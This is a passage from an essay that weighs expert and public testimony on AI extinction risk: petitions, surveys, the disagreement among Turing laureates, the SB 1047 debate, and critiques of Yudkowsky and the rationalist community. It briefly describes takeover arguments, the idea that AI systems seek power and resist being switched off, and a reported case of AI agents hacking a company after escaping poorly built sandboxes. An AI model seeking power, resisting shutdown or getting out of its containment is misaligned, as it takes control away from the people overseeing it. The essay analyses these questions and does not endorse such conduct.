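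The largest gap in the evidence is that the center published no count of the people who declined. It mentioned only that leaders from Meta had not signed. Six leading AI conferences and journals had about 20,000 authors with findable addresses in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. If 5% of those authors, or 1,000 people, thought preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, the center would have needed about one in three of them to collect 350 names. If half of the authors thought so, it would have needed about one in thirty. An organiser with good contacts could manage either, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of whether the opinion was fringe or common.

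The list of signatories refutes the idea that no serious AI researcher holds the view, and its first two names would have been enough for that. People have since used the list to support stronger claims. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 policy paper, claims "a broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI is a significant threat, then immediately cites the "hundreds of luminaries" who signed. Hundreds of signatories are consistent with a consensus, but also with only one in twenty researchers holding the view.

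### The suspicion of marketing

Much of the press coverage in 2023 was about the chief executives. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) cited its columnist Brian Merchant's March argument that, for someone in the position of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves your marketing strategy". A product that could end the world must be powerful, and power appeals to investors and customers. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz pointed out that the center's funding was opaque and speculated about a link to the executives' calls for regulation. Facebook had earlier asked for regulation and then took part when legislators wrote it. The Atlantic noted that executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had toured legislatures for several weeks before the statement, calling for limited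 regulation.

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, accused "AI bros" of pointing at a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. Goudarzi (2023), who quoted her in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked why anyone would keep improving a technology they feared so much. That is a charge of inconsistency, like a child answering a parent's warning about smoking by pointing out that the parent smokes. An executive might reply that rivals would go ahead anyway, though that could be an excuse.

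These charges are relevant to the executives' testimony. If Altman would have signed the 2023 statement whether or not he believed it, his signature is not evidence of the risk. It is hard to say how likely that is. Companies rarely promote a product by saying it may kill their customers, and an executive who says so risks stricter regulation than he wants. A person can also believe a warning and profit from it.

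The charge covers only some of the signatories, though. Twenty of the first fifty have company posts, and the other thirty include Hinton, Bengio, Barto and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. An essay in Undark tried to extend the charge to the scientists, arguing that they gain when the public believes their work is important enough to end human existence. "Doomsaying is great marketing", it concluded. But researchers also gain when the public believes their work is safe, because frightened voters may restrict it. The same reasoning would therefore discredit the scientists who refused to sign.

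The center said in its defence that it wanted to open discussion. That describes the organisers' purpose but doesn't answer a suspicion about the signatories, whose purpose may have been different. The center did not immediately reply to the newspaper about its funding.

### What people meant by signing the pause letter

Two months before the extinction statement, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, published a longer open letter. It called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Before publication, the institute asked hundreds of researchers and people in industry to sign the letter, and within two months it had over 50,000 signatures.

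For a university course paper, *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked some of the early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly all the early ones from MIT. They got 37 contributions from 143 emails and interviewed 21 people. The participants ranged from retired academics to chief executives, and those quoted approved the way the paper represented them.

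Almost none of them had much hope of a pause when they signed, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One person, who asked for anonymity, had not read the whole letter.

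The participants signed because they all thought AI companies were moving too fast. Some wanted to give developers an excuse to be cautious, and others hoped to reach regulators or the public. Their own worries were mostly about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the concentration of power, though a few feared extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1% chance of extinction would be reason enough to stop. Baeza-Yates thought the letter was mistaken, but the earlier signatories helped persuade him to sign. He said he knew that "given the main signatories" it could have a public impact.

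About three quarters of the people the students approached did not take part, and signatories with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves than those who simply agreed. The study is therefore poor evidence of how common reservations were, but it is good evidence that some well-known early signatories had reservations that the list did not show.

The finding applies only partly to the extinction statement. The pause letter combined a diagnosis, several fears and a specific demand, so a person could sign because they agreed with one part and tolerate the rest. Hendrycks's 22-word statement largely avoided this problem because it was a single sentence about extinction. But with so short a text, readers can't tell from a signature whether someone thinks about extinction every day or just believes it merits some official attention.

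### Asking researchers instead of recruiting signatories

Survey organisers, by contrast, choose whom to approach before they know what those people think, and they report how many did not answer.

The best-known survey of this kind is by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which has run it several times since 2016. For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues. They heard from 2,778, or around 15% of those they reached. Half of those who answered gave a probability of 5% or more that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. On one version of the question, the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave large numbers.

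Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the objection that such questions suggest the idea they are meant to measure. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, thought many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective and declined to answer. If many sceptics did the same, the 5% figure is too high.

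AI Impacts has a fairly strong reply. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", it paid people to take part, and 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than people, and they are unlikely to have joined to promote a cause. But about 15% of people who look at the questions leave without answering any, as Dietterich did, so their absence may bias the results somewhat.

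The reply raises a new problem, because if researchers who have hardly considered the question give the same answer as everyone else, it is unclear what knowledge that answer reflects. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that 78% of the experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", one of the central arguments for the extinction-risk claim, which holds that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off.

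Surveying only people who know the arguments doesn't solve this, because they are not a neutral sample either. A reader commenting on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* observed that people who think very advanced AI is far away are less likely to go into AI safety, and that those who worry more about present harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and stay away from AI safety meetings. Safety specialists are mostly people who chose the field because they were already worried, but many of the machine-learning authors in a broader survey have not studied the question.

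*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much self-selection can shift a result. Before an event at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a version of the AI Impacts question. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% for the researchers. The paper attributes the gap partly to the kind of people who attend such an event, though the wording also differed slightly and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys. Self-selection is even stronger in a list of signatories, because it includes only people who agree with the statement.

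*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, whose results seem at first to contradict those of AI Impacts. The team wrote to 99,516 authors of AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% of researchers named existential risk. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Another 4% mentioned alignment and control, which is nearly the same subject as existential risk. 87% of researchers said that the benefits of AI were greater than the risks or about equal to them.

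| Source | People approached | People who signed or answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | No figure published | More than 350 at launch | All agree with one sentence |
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | About 20,000 | 2,778 | Median 5% chance of extinction or similar |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 analysed | 3% name existential risk as their top worry |

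The survey's organisers present the 3% as a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets, and criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they could see the future. AI Impacts points to the survey's low response rate of about 4%. But both results can be right. A homeowner who worries most about the mortgage may still insure against fire, and a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance yet worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The AI Impacts survey supports the claim that many researchers consider the risk non-negligible, while the other survey makes it hard to maintain that the risk preoccupies them.

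Both surveys are old for this field, and opinion may have changed a good deal since. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This is a larger share than the older figures would suggest. But the answers are about policy, and a researcher might want to slow down because of fraud or unemployment, as most of the students' interviewees did in 2023.

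### What breadth adds

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human minds, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* gives the full wording. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories at launch. By that evening the institute reported over 15,000 and was inviting anyone who agreed to sign.

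Hinton, Bengio and Russell also signed the 2025 statement, along with Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the musician will.i.am, the businessman Richard Branson, and Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump. The institute drew attention to this mix, asking who would have predicted that Bannon and Susan Rice, national security adviser to Barack Obama, would sign the same letter. Journalists also emphasized it. Of the four signatories named in the headline *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025), only Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, has a background in computing.

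Prince Harry's signature adds almost nothing to Hinton's as evidence that superintelligence would be dangerous. He has not studied the question, and if he formed his view by listening to experts like Hinton, he is repeating them. Disliking Bannon gives readers no reason to count his signature against the claim, unless they think he is more likely to oppose harmless technologies than harmful ones.

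The signatories' political breadth weakens one debunking argument, that people fear AI because their party does and would say the same whatever the facts were. Party loyalty can't explain why Bannon and Rice both signed. Another shared cause might, such as the distrust of large technology companies common on the American left and right.

The range of signatories matters more to the demand for a prohibition than to the claim of danger. An engineer can estimate the chance that the dam will fail, but her training doesn't tell her how much risk the people living below should accept in return for cheap electricity. They have a say in that because they would drown. Whether to prohibit superintelligence, as the 2025 statement proposes, is also a decision about acceptable risk, and one of the statement's two conditions for lifting the prohibition is public consent. Actors and princes can say whether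 they consent as well as computer scientists can, but each signature shows only one person's opinion.

Opinion polls measure public opinion much better than a list of famous people does. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an October 2026 poll in which 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too fast, 27% that the pace was about right and 8% that it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and the worry crossed party lines. These results support the institute's claim of breadth as far as concern about AI goes, but public support for a ban is less certain. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarised a poll from the previous month as finding that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Someone could hold that view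 and still want to prohibit superintelligence, since it is only one direction that development might take.

The other condition, a broad scientific consensus, leaves the question to the experts, but the statement gives no method for deciding when they agree. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute again spoke for the experts in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a statement against the pursuit of AI that can build its own successors. Its summary begins "Experts agree". The survey Sandle had reported eleven days earlier found that a majority of researchers favoured slowing or stopping, while a large minority did not express that view.

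## Equal credentials and opposite conclusions

Goldman suggested that laypeople choose between experts partly by their credentials, but this doesn't help when the experts have the same credentials. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun isn't worried about that "at all".

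### Three winners of one prize

Hinton worries mainly about control. He accepts the argument from instrumental convergence, that almost any goal gives an AI system reason to seek power, and adds that people have hardly any experience of less intelligent beings controlling more intelligent ones. In August 2025 he gave the example of a baby, which can control its mother because her instincts lead her to serve it. He proposed that developers try to give AI similar instincts.

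Bengio shares this worry and puts more stress on competition between companies. In November 2026 he said that "we're racing towards huge dangers", which CBS News used as its headline. He and Hinton had given some of their reasons in the August 2024 *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They wrote that companies were building AI agents that could take significant actions without human direction, and that these systems were becoming more capable than people in more and more fields. They did not trust companies to take enough care voluntarily, because the companies had "massive incentives to do otherwise".

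LeCun thinks that an AI takeover is science fiction. At an event in Seoul in October 2026, he said that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity, according to Park Ji-eun (2026), reporting for the Korean site iNews24. He said that outside mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces knowledge that people have already accumulated. He expects gradual progress in many fields, so that no superhuman system could suddenly appear and take over. He also thinks that developing AI with suitable safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft.

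The exceptions he allows are large, since AI companies build new models by writing software. But his point about gradual progress doesn't depend on them. If AI improves slowly, people have time to notice a fault in one system before they build a stronger one. Hinton and Bengio expect people to have less time, and wrote in 2024 that some catastrophic risks could emerge "within years, rather than decades".

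The two sides can agree about an incident and draw opposite conclusions from it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, acting autonomously, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done what people asked, and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable". Someone who fears extinction can accept all of that and be more frightened, because OpenAI had every reason to prevent the hack and still failed to. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher said that same week that the labs' poor grasp of cybersecurity was a main reason AI might do great harm. LeCun and this researcher agree about the fault but differ over how likely companies are to fix it in time.

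LeCun also called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "deluded" and "crazy". Readers can ignore those remarks and still learn from what he says about sandboxes.

A Turing Award can't settle the disagreement, because laureates hold both views. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% belief in the extinction-risk claim, and gives any laureate's warning a likelihood ratio of 3 and any laureate's reassurance a ratio of one third. Hinton's warning raises the reader's belief to 25%, LeCun's reassurance lowers it to 10%, and Bengio's warning raises it to 25% again. That last step is justified only if Bengio reached his view independently of Hinton, and the two have been close colleagues for decades. But LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory in the 1980s and with Bengio at Bell Labs in the 1990s, so a shared background doesn't guarantee agreement. Hinton and Bengio also came to their present view late,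 around 2023, and it is an uncomfortable one for people who spent their careers making neural networks work. Bengio's agreement therefore deserves some weight, but three people are a very small sample.

### Whether builders of AI can forecast its effects

To forecast extinction, a person has to know how companies, governments and everyone else will behave, as well as how neural networks work. The software engineer Bryan Cantrill made this objection to Hinton in *Fool's Expertise* (2026), after hearing the journalist Ezra Klein ask Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, how he could disagree with such pioneers. Cantrill gives the example of radiology. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Radiologists are still at work, and Cantrill thinks Hinton got this wrong because he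 never asked what they do all day, which includes much besides interpreting images. Cantrill does exaggerate the forecast a little, saying Hinton predicted that radiology would cease to exist by 2021.

Hinton was wrong about a job he had never done. He is much better placed to judge how training shapes what a network does, and the argument about extinction depends partly on that. But a historian of industrial accidents may know more than he does about whether a company would switch off a profitable system that had begun to misbehave.

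The same limit applies to LeCun, whose comparison with jet aircraft assumes that companies will adopt safety standards and keep to them. He has also misjudged the technology. In January 2022 he said that a model trained on text would not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes such things down. By the following year, chatbots were correctly answering that the object would move. LeCun had expected them to fail, though he still maintains that they don't properly understand the physical world, and a correct answer doesn't prove that they do.

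Some sceptics would narrow the range of qualified speakers further. Michael I. Jordan, an emeritus professor at Berkeley and a pioneer of machine learning, complained in an interview with Cerf (2026), published as *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that many of the young people at AI companies who discuss such scenarios "aren't really engineers" and come from philosophy or the humanities. The complaint doesn't apply to Hinton or Bengio. It also fits badly with Jordan's own work, which treats AI as an economic and social phenomenon. If he is right, engineers need help from other disciplines to predict what AI will do.

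### What changed when Hinton and LeCun left their companies

Hinton worked at Google and LeCun at Meta, each for a decade or more, and both have left. A critic who thinks a salary decided what either man said can compare that man's statements from before and after he left.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 and began to warn publicly of extinction. He had become worried while still on the staff, and he said he resigned so that he could speak without considering the effect on Google. The job seems to have affected what he said more than what he believed. His earlier silence was therefore poor evidence that he was unworried, and the silence of people who still work at AI companies deserves the same caution. His Google salary is also unlikely to explain his warning, since he gave it up to speak, though at 75, after ten years there, he gave up less than a younger researcher would have.

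LeCun publicly ridiculed the fear of extinction while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, and he was still doing so in October 2026, after leaving to found AMI Labs. If he had held this view because Meta was paying him, it should have softened after he left, so the simplest version of the charge of bias is probably wrong.

This is a weaker test than it looks, because LeCun moved from one AI company to another. In June 2026, Constantin reported in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* that LeCun was raising $1 billion for his new venture. LeCun says that AI needs a new kind of system to understand the physical world. Investors who thought today's language models were about to outdo humanity would have little reason to fund a replacement for them. LeCun would therefore have a motive to keep dismissing the danger even if he had come to doubt his own view. People also dislike retracting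 what they have said in public for years. His consistency is some evidence that his opinion didn't depend on Meta paying him, but it is almost no evidence that he is right about AI.

A reversal would have been more informative. If LeCun had left Meta and begun to warn of extinction, his earlier reassurances would have lost most of their value. His new warning would have carried unusual weight because it went against both his reputation and his business.

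Bengio has spent most of his career in universities, but he too has a stake in the argument. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that raises money to build safer AI. Donors would have less reason to support it if they thought the danger was small.

### The rival endorsements of SB 1047

In 2024 a disagreement among eminent researchers reached the California legislature. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, had introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), the bill would have required developers of these models to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, which could fall far short of extinction. Developers would also have had to publish a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, and keep the ability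 to shut down any model they controlled.

Hinton and Bengio, whom journalists call godfathers of AI, supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, called its "godmother", opposed it. Li is a Stanford computer scientist whose vast collection of labelled images helped start the boom in deep learning. In her *Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*, Nancy Pelosi (2024), the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and referred readers to Li, "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher". Wiener's office also appealed to researchers' standing. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, it claimed the support of "both of the top two most cited AI researchers of all time". Because eminent researchers disagreed about the bill, legislators could not settle the question simply by deferring to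 eminence.

Pelosi could have repeated Li's reasons instead of her titles. In an opinion article for *Fortune*, Li (2024) objected that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable when somebody else misused it, although no developer can foresee every use. She also objected to the shutdown requirement, which she called a "kill switch". She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on open models, which anyone can download and modify, if the original developer might switch them off. Universities rely on such models for teaching and research. She thought the cost threshold was arbitrary, and complained that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

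Nine days later Bengio (2024) replied in the same magazine that the bill required developers to be able to shut down only the models under their own control, an exception meant for open models. Gary Marcus made the same point in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*. Anyone can check this by reading the bill, whatever their credentials, and Kohler reports that amendments had limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer".

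The exception addresses the fear that a downloaded model might stop working, but not the fear that companies would stop releasing open models. A company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so if it has to guard against misuse, it may decide not to release the model. Andrew Ng, another Stanford computer scientist, argued in KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* that this would make AI less safe, because researchers would find it harder to study the best models and spot their problems. Bengio thought companies should take more care before releasing a model because they can't recall it. He cited an open model that people were using to generate child pornography on a massive scale.

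Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, also signed the August letter from Bengio and Hinton. They argued that the bill was light regulation. It required no licence and let companies assess their own risks. It also covered every developer doing business in California, so a company could not avoid the bill by moving its headquarters. Legislators could check these points themselves, and Lessig's legal training is well suited to them.

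Bengio and colleagues relied on their standing to support their claims about the danger itself. They wrote in their letter that "as some of the experts who understand these systems most" they could say confidently that the risks justified safety tests. Li and Ng could have described themselves in the same words. Bengio and colleagues also argued that companies should not mind being accountable for the risks if the risks really are science fiction. This is a poor argument because tests and audits cost money whether or not there is any danger.

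Opponents of the bill also asked who would profit from it. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety had helped draft it, and in July 2024 Pirate Wires, an online publication, reported that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a company, Gray Swan. According to the article, the company's safety tools seemed suited to producing the data that the bill's auditors would want. Six days later Gray Swan (2024) replied that it was not a compliance auditor, would not become one and took no position on the bill. It added that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, valued the stake at about $20 million.

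It was fair for critics to raise the conflict and look hard at the clause on audits. But Hendrycks had organised the extinction statement more than a year before Gray Swan's launch, so the company does not explain his concern about AI. Someone who wanted the bill for the money would also be unlikely to give up the money to help it pass. Opponents could still argue that the audits would be expensive or useless, which is an objection to the bill rather than to Hendrycks.

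Alexander pointed out that Li had a financial interest too. Her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). Its backers included Marc Andreessen's investment firm, which was campaigning against the bill, and Alexander complained that neither her article nor the congressional statements citing her mentioned this. Readers deserved to know it, just as they deserved to know that Wiener's office had facilitated Bengio's article, which a note under the article disclosed. Neither fact changes which models the bill would have required developers to be able to shut down.

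Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) cited no researcher from either side, and he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and so imposed strict standards on large models even for basic tasks. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

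Alexander doubted that Newsom was sincere, but he also answered the argument. A law covering only large models would have regulated more than the veto, which left models of every size alone. Newsom might have replied that a badly designed law is hard to replace. Readers can weigh these two points without knowing either man's motives. Newsom also proposed that researchers led by Li devise new safeguards, so her standing may have influenced him even though he did not mention it in the message.

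### An author without a degree

Eliezer Yudkowsky has no Turing Award and no degree. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about what would follow if a company built superintelligence with current methods. They argue that developers cannot tell much from an AI system's training about what it will want once it is far more powerful. They compare this to evolution, which gave people appetites that helped them survive and reproduce. Nobody could easily have predicted from this that people would come to like sucralose and sex with contraception. They conclude that a superintelligent system would probably want something that did not require human beings, and that it would kill them in the course of getting it.

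Two British reviews drew attention to Yudkowsky's unusual career. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, began with his two decades of influencing powerful people "through blogging and fanfiction". The Spectator's *The end is nigh* mentioned his Harry Potter fan fiction ("yes, really") before discussing the book. The reviewer added that the stories had inspired a cryptocurrency executive whose firm was part of a notorious collapse, and an activist whose followers are accused of murder. This is guilt by association, and the link is weak, since these are people who liked his stories. None of it is evidence about whether training can give an AI system reliable goals.

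The book's promoters used endorsements from people with credentials to make up for the ones Yudkowsky lacks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies* reproduces endorsements from the book's website by the actor Stephen Fry, the geneticist George Church and the economist Ben Bernanke, who won a Nobel Prize for research on banks. Bengio, whose credential is more relevant, wrote only that exploring such possibilities helps to bring out critical risks. Another supporter called Yudkowsky the founder of AI alignment, which is a kind of credential, but also told people to evaluate the arguments for themselves.

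Yudkowsky's lack of a degree matters when he asks readers to take his word. Mowshowitz reports that Yudkowsky and Soares put humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence at between about 0.5% and 2%. Readers cannot calculate that figure from the book's premises, so they have to rely on the two men's judgment, and it is reasonable to ask what qualifies them to make the estimate. A computer science degree would show that people who knew the subject had once examined Yudkowsky. Without one, readers have less evidence of his qualifications, although more than twenty years of work on the question is better evidence of familiarity with it than most degrees would be.

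His record as a forecaster is more damaging than his lack of a diploma. According to The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), he once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". That is a good reason to discount his confidence, but the reviewer remarked that a person can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

The argument about training would be just as strong if Soares had written it without Yudkowsky, or if a professor had written it. To reject it, a critic has to find a false premise or a step that doesn't follow. Kelsey Piper made this point in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, writing that the only question that matters about such a book is whether its central claim is correct.

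In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Mowshowitz quotes Marcus's review, which reduces the book to three premises: superintelligence will come, it will seek to eliminate all humans, and only a decision not to build it can prevent this. Marcus thought the second and third premises much shakier than the authors claim, because existing systems have shown no malice and people might survive an attack and fight back. Mowshowitz answered that the book assumes only indifference, not malice, as when people destroy things that happen to be in their way. He added that a large chance of an AI system winning, even without certainty, would be reason enough not to build it.

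The economist Robin Hanson disputed the premise about training. He argued that developers can predict something about a system's later behaviour from how they trained it, and that they may have a long time to observe and correct it. Mowshowitz replied that the authors never said training reveals nothing. This is a real disagreement about how much training reveals, and experiments on AI systems could narrow it.

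Opponents could attack some of the critics for their credentials or interests. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, conceded at the start that she was not the most qualified person to judge the book, and then criticised it for examples that don't quite make sense and premises that the authors don't fully explain. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the website of their company, Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They have an obvious interest in the book being wrong, but anyone can test the charge in their title by checking whether the book makes a prediction that could fail before superintelligence arrives.

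Many readers cannot judge the premise about training and will have to rely on someone else's opinion. They may reasonably prefer the opinion of a researcher who has trained neural networks to Yudkowsky's. But Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have all trained them, and they disagree: Hinton and Bengio are afraid of what neural networks may become, while LeCun is not.

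## The charge that concern about AI is a religion or a cult

Critics of Yudkowsky often go on to criticize the people around him. In the late 2000s he wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on clear thinking, and in 2009 their readers began to gather on the website LessWrong. These readers call themselves rationalists. Many live around Berkeley, California, and many think AI may well destroy humanity. Outsiders have compared them to a religion or a cult for at least ten years. If belonging to the group explained their belief about AI, a listener could discount many warnings at once. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a separate charge, that AI risk belongs to a family of ideologies they call TESCREAL.

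### The inside view and the outside view

In October 2016 Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave a talk in Zagreb about "the idea that eats smart people". He published the text as *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) summarised it this June.

Cegłowski was replying to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book, also called *Superintelligence*, had brought the fear to a wide public. Cegłowski reduced Bostrom's case to six premises: thinking minds exist, the brain is ordinary matter, minds far cleverer than ours are possible, computers can still become much faster, an electronic mind would work at electronic speed, and an AI system with almost any goal would try to improve itself. If all six are true, a system that reached human level could soon far surpass it.

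He answered this case twice, first from what he calls the inside view, which means engaging with the claim itself. He doubted that intelligence is a single quantity that anyone could maximise. Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, he said, and an AI system on a server would also have to get its way by talking. He added that an intelligent being might have no ambition, like a brilliant roommate of his who lay around playing World of Warcraft. He also doubted that a neural network could upgrade itself piece by piece, since nobody can find the part of their own brain that is good at neurosurgery and operate on it to improve it.

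The argument about the cat has held up badly, since OpenAI's agents did not have to persuade anyone when they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The argument about neurosurgery had a gap from the start, because a system would not have to operate on itself if it could design and train a successor, as human researchers do. The question of ambition is still open.

His second set of answers takes the outside view and concerns the believers. Suppose some people in funny robes come to the door and announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour their case seems irrefutable. But they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and the householder knows from experience what such groups usually are. The outside view, Cegłowski said, "doesn't care about content". Applied to AI, his argument is roughly this:

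1. Fear of superintelligence offers believers what religions offer, including a godlike being, immortality, an approaching end and a reason to give money.
2. The believers are clever enough to convince a listener whether or not they are right.
3. A listener should therefore hesitate to take the fear seriously, even if he can't refute the arguments for it.

Cegłowski supported the second premise with an essay by Scott Alexander, himself one of the best-known rationalist writers. When Alexander was a young man, every crackpot history he read convinced him completely, and so did every rebuttal. The histories contradicted one another, so he concluded that he could not trust his own sense of being convinced. Cegłowski recognised the problem from his twenties, when he used to drive home through the Vermont woods listening to a late-night radio show about conspiracies, and sometimes pulled over,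 sure that a UFO was about to abduct him.

This is a good defence of the outside view for people who cannot check an argument. If a group would persuade a listener nine times out of ten whether it was right or wrong, his being persuaded is no evidence that it is right (the likelihood ratio is 1), and he should return to his earlier belief. The same caution applies to every gifted speaker, including one who uses humour and says he wants to "vaccinate" his audience.

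Speaking in unison is a stronger warning sign to the householder than the robes are, because it suggests that the visitors do not form their opinions separately. Many of Cegłowski's complaints about AI believers are about superficial oddities, like the robes, or about what the belief does to people. He says that they imagine they are Batman, ignore the poverty around them in California and call people they consider ineffective "non-player characters". Such complaints are weak evidence that the belief is false, because a true belief can make people insufferable too. Two of his complaints do bear on reliability. He says that enthusiasts win credibility with one another by having more outlandish ideas, and that nobody can test the ideas by experiment. For the first, he offered only his impressions of Silicon Valley.

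Cegłowski began the talk with the physicists who asked in 1945 whether the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. He called this "a legitimate concern" and said they could settle it by calculation because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has such laws for AI, so the inside view is harder to apply. But an observer who took the outside view of Los Alamos would have seen a secretive group in a remote compound talking about the end of the world.

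### A match with a definition

Andreessen made the charge more bluntly in June 2023, in the essay on the website of his firm, a16z. His argument has four steps:

1. People who warn of extinction make extreme demands, up to air strikes on data centres.
2. They have no secret knowledge that would justify such demands.
3. They fit the pattern of a millenarian cult, a group that expects a sudden transformation of the world which only the devout will bring about or survive.
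4. Their extremism therefore comes from a frenzy they have worked themselves into, and it should not decide the law.

For the third step, Andreessen copied a definition of millenarianism from Wikipedia and inserted his own words in square brackets. After "a new, purified world" he wrote "AI bans". Where the definition says believers will be rewarded, he added that others might at least acknowledge that they had been right. With insertions this loose, the definition would also fit campaigners against nuclear weapons. An essay from the Social Science Research Council has a similar template for stories of apocalypse, which starts with a prophecy that "serves as an alert" and urges people to prepare, as a flood warning also does.

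Some of what Andreessen cites is documented, though the frenzy is his own inference. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced cryptocurrency executive, gave money to the cause. Andreessen mentions a "full panoply of cult behaviors" but describes hardly any, and he doesn't say how the group recruits people or what happens to members who doubt.

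Andreessen's own forecast also sounds religious, so if resembling a religion were enough to discredit a forecast, it would discredit both sides. He promises every child an AI tutor with "the machine version of infinite love". The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, pointed out that Andreessen describes AI as infinitely compassionate in the hopeful passages but as mere code, with no wants, when he responds to people's fears. *The Singularity is Nigh!*, an essay in The Economist from the same year, described the backlash against AI risk as itself becoming a "religion of the engineers".

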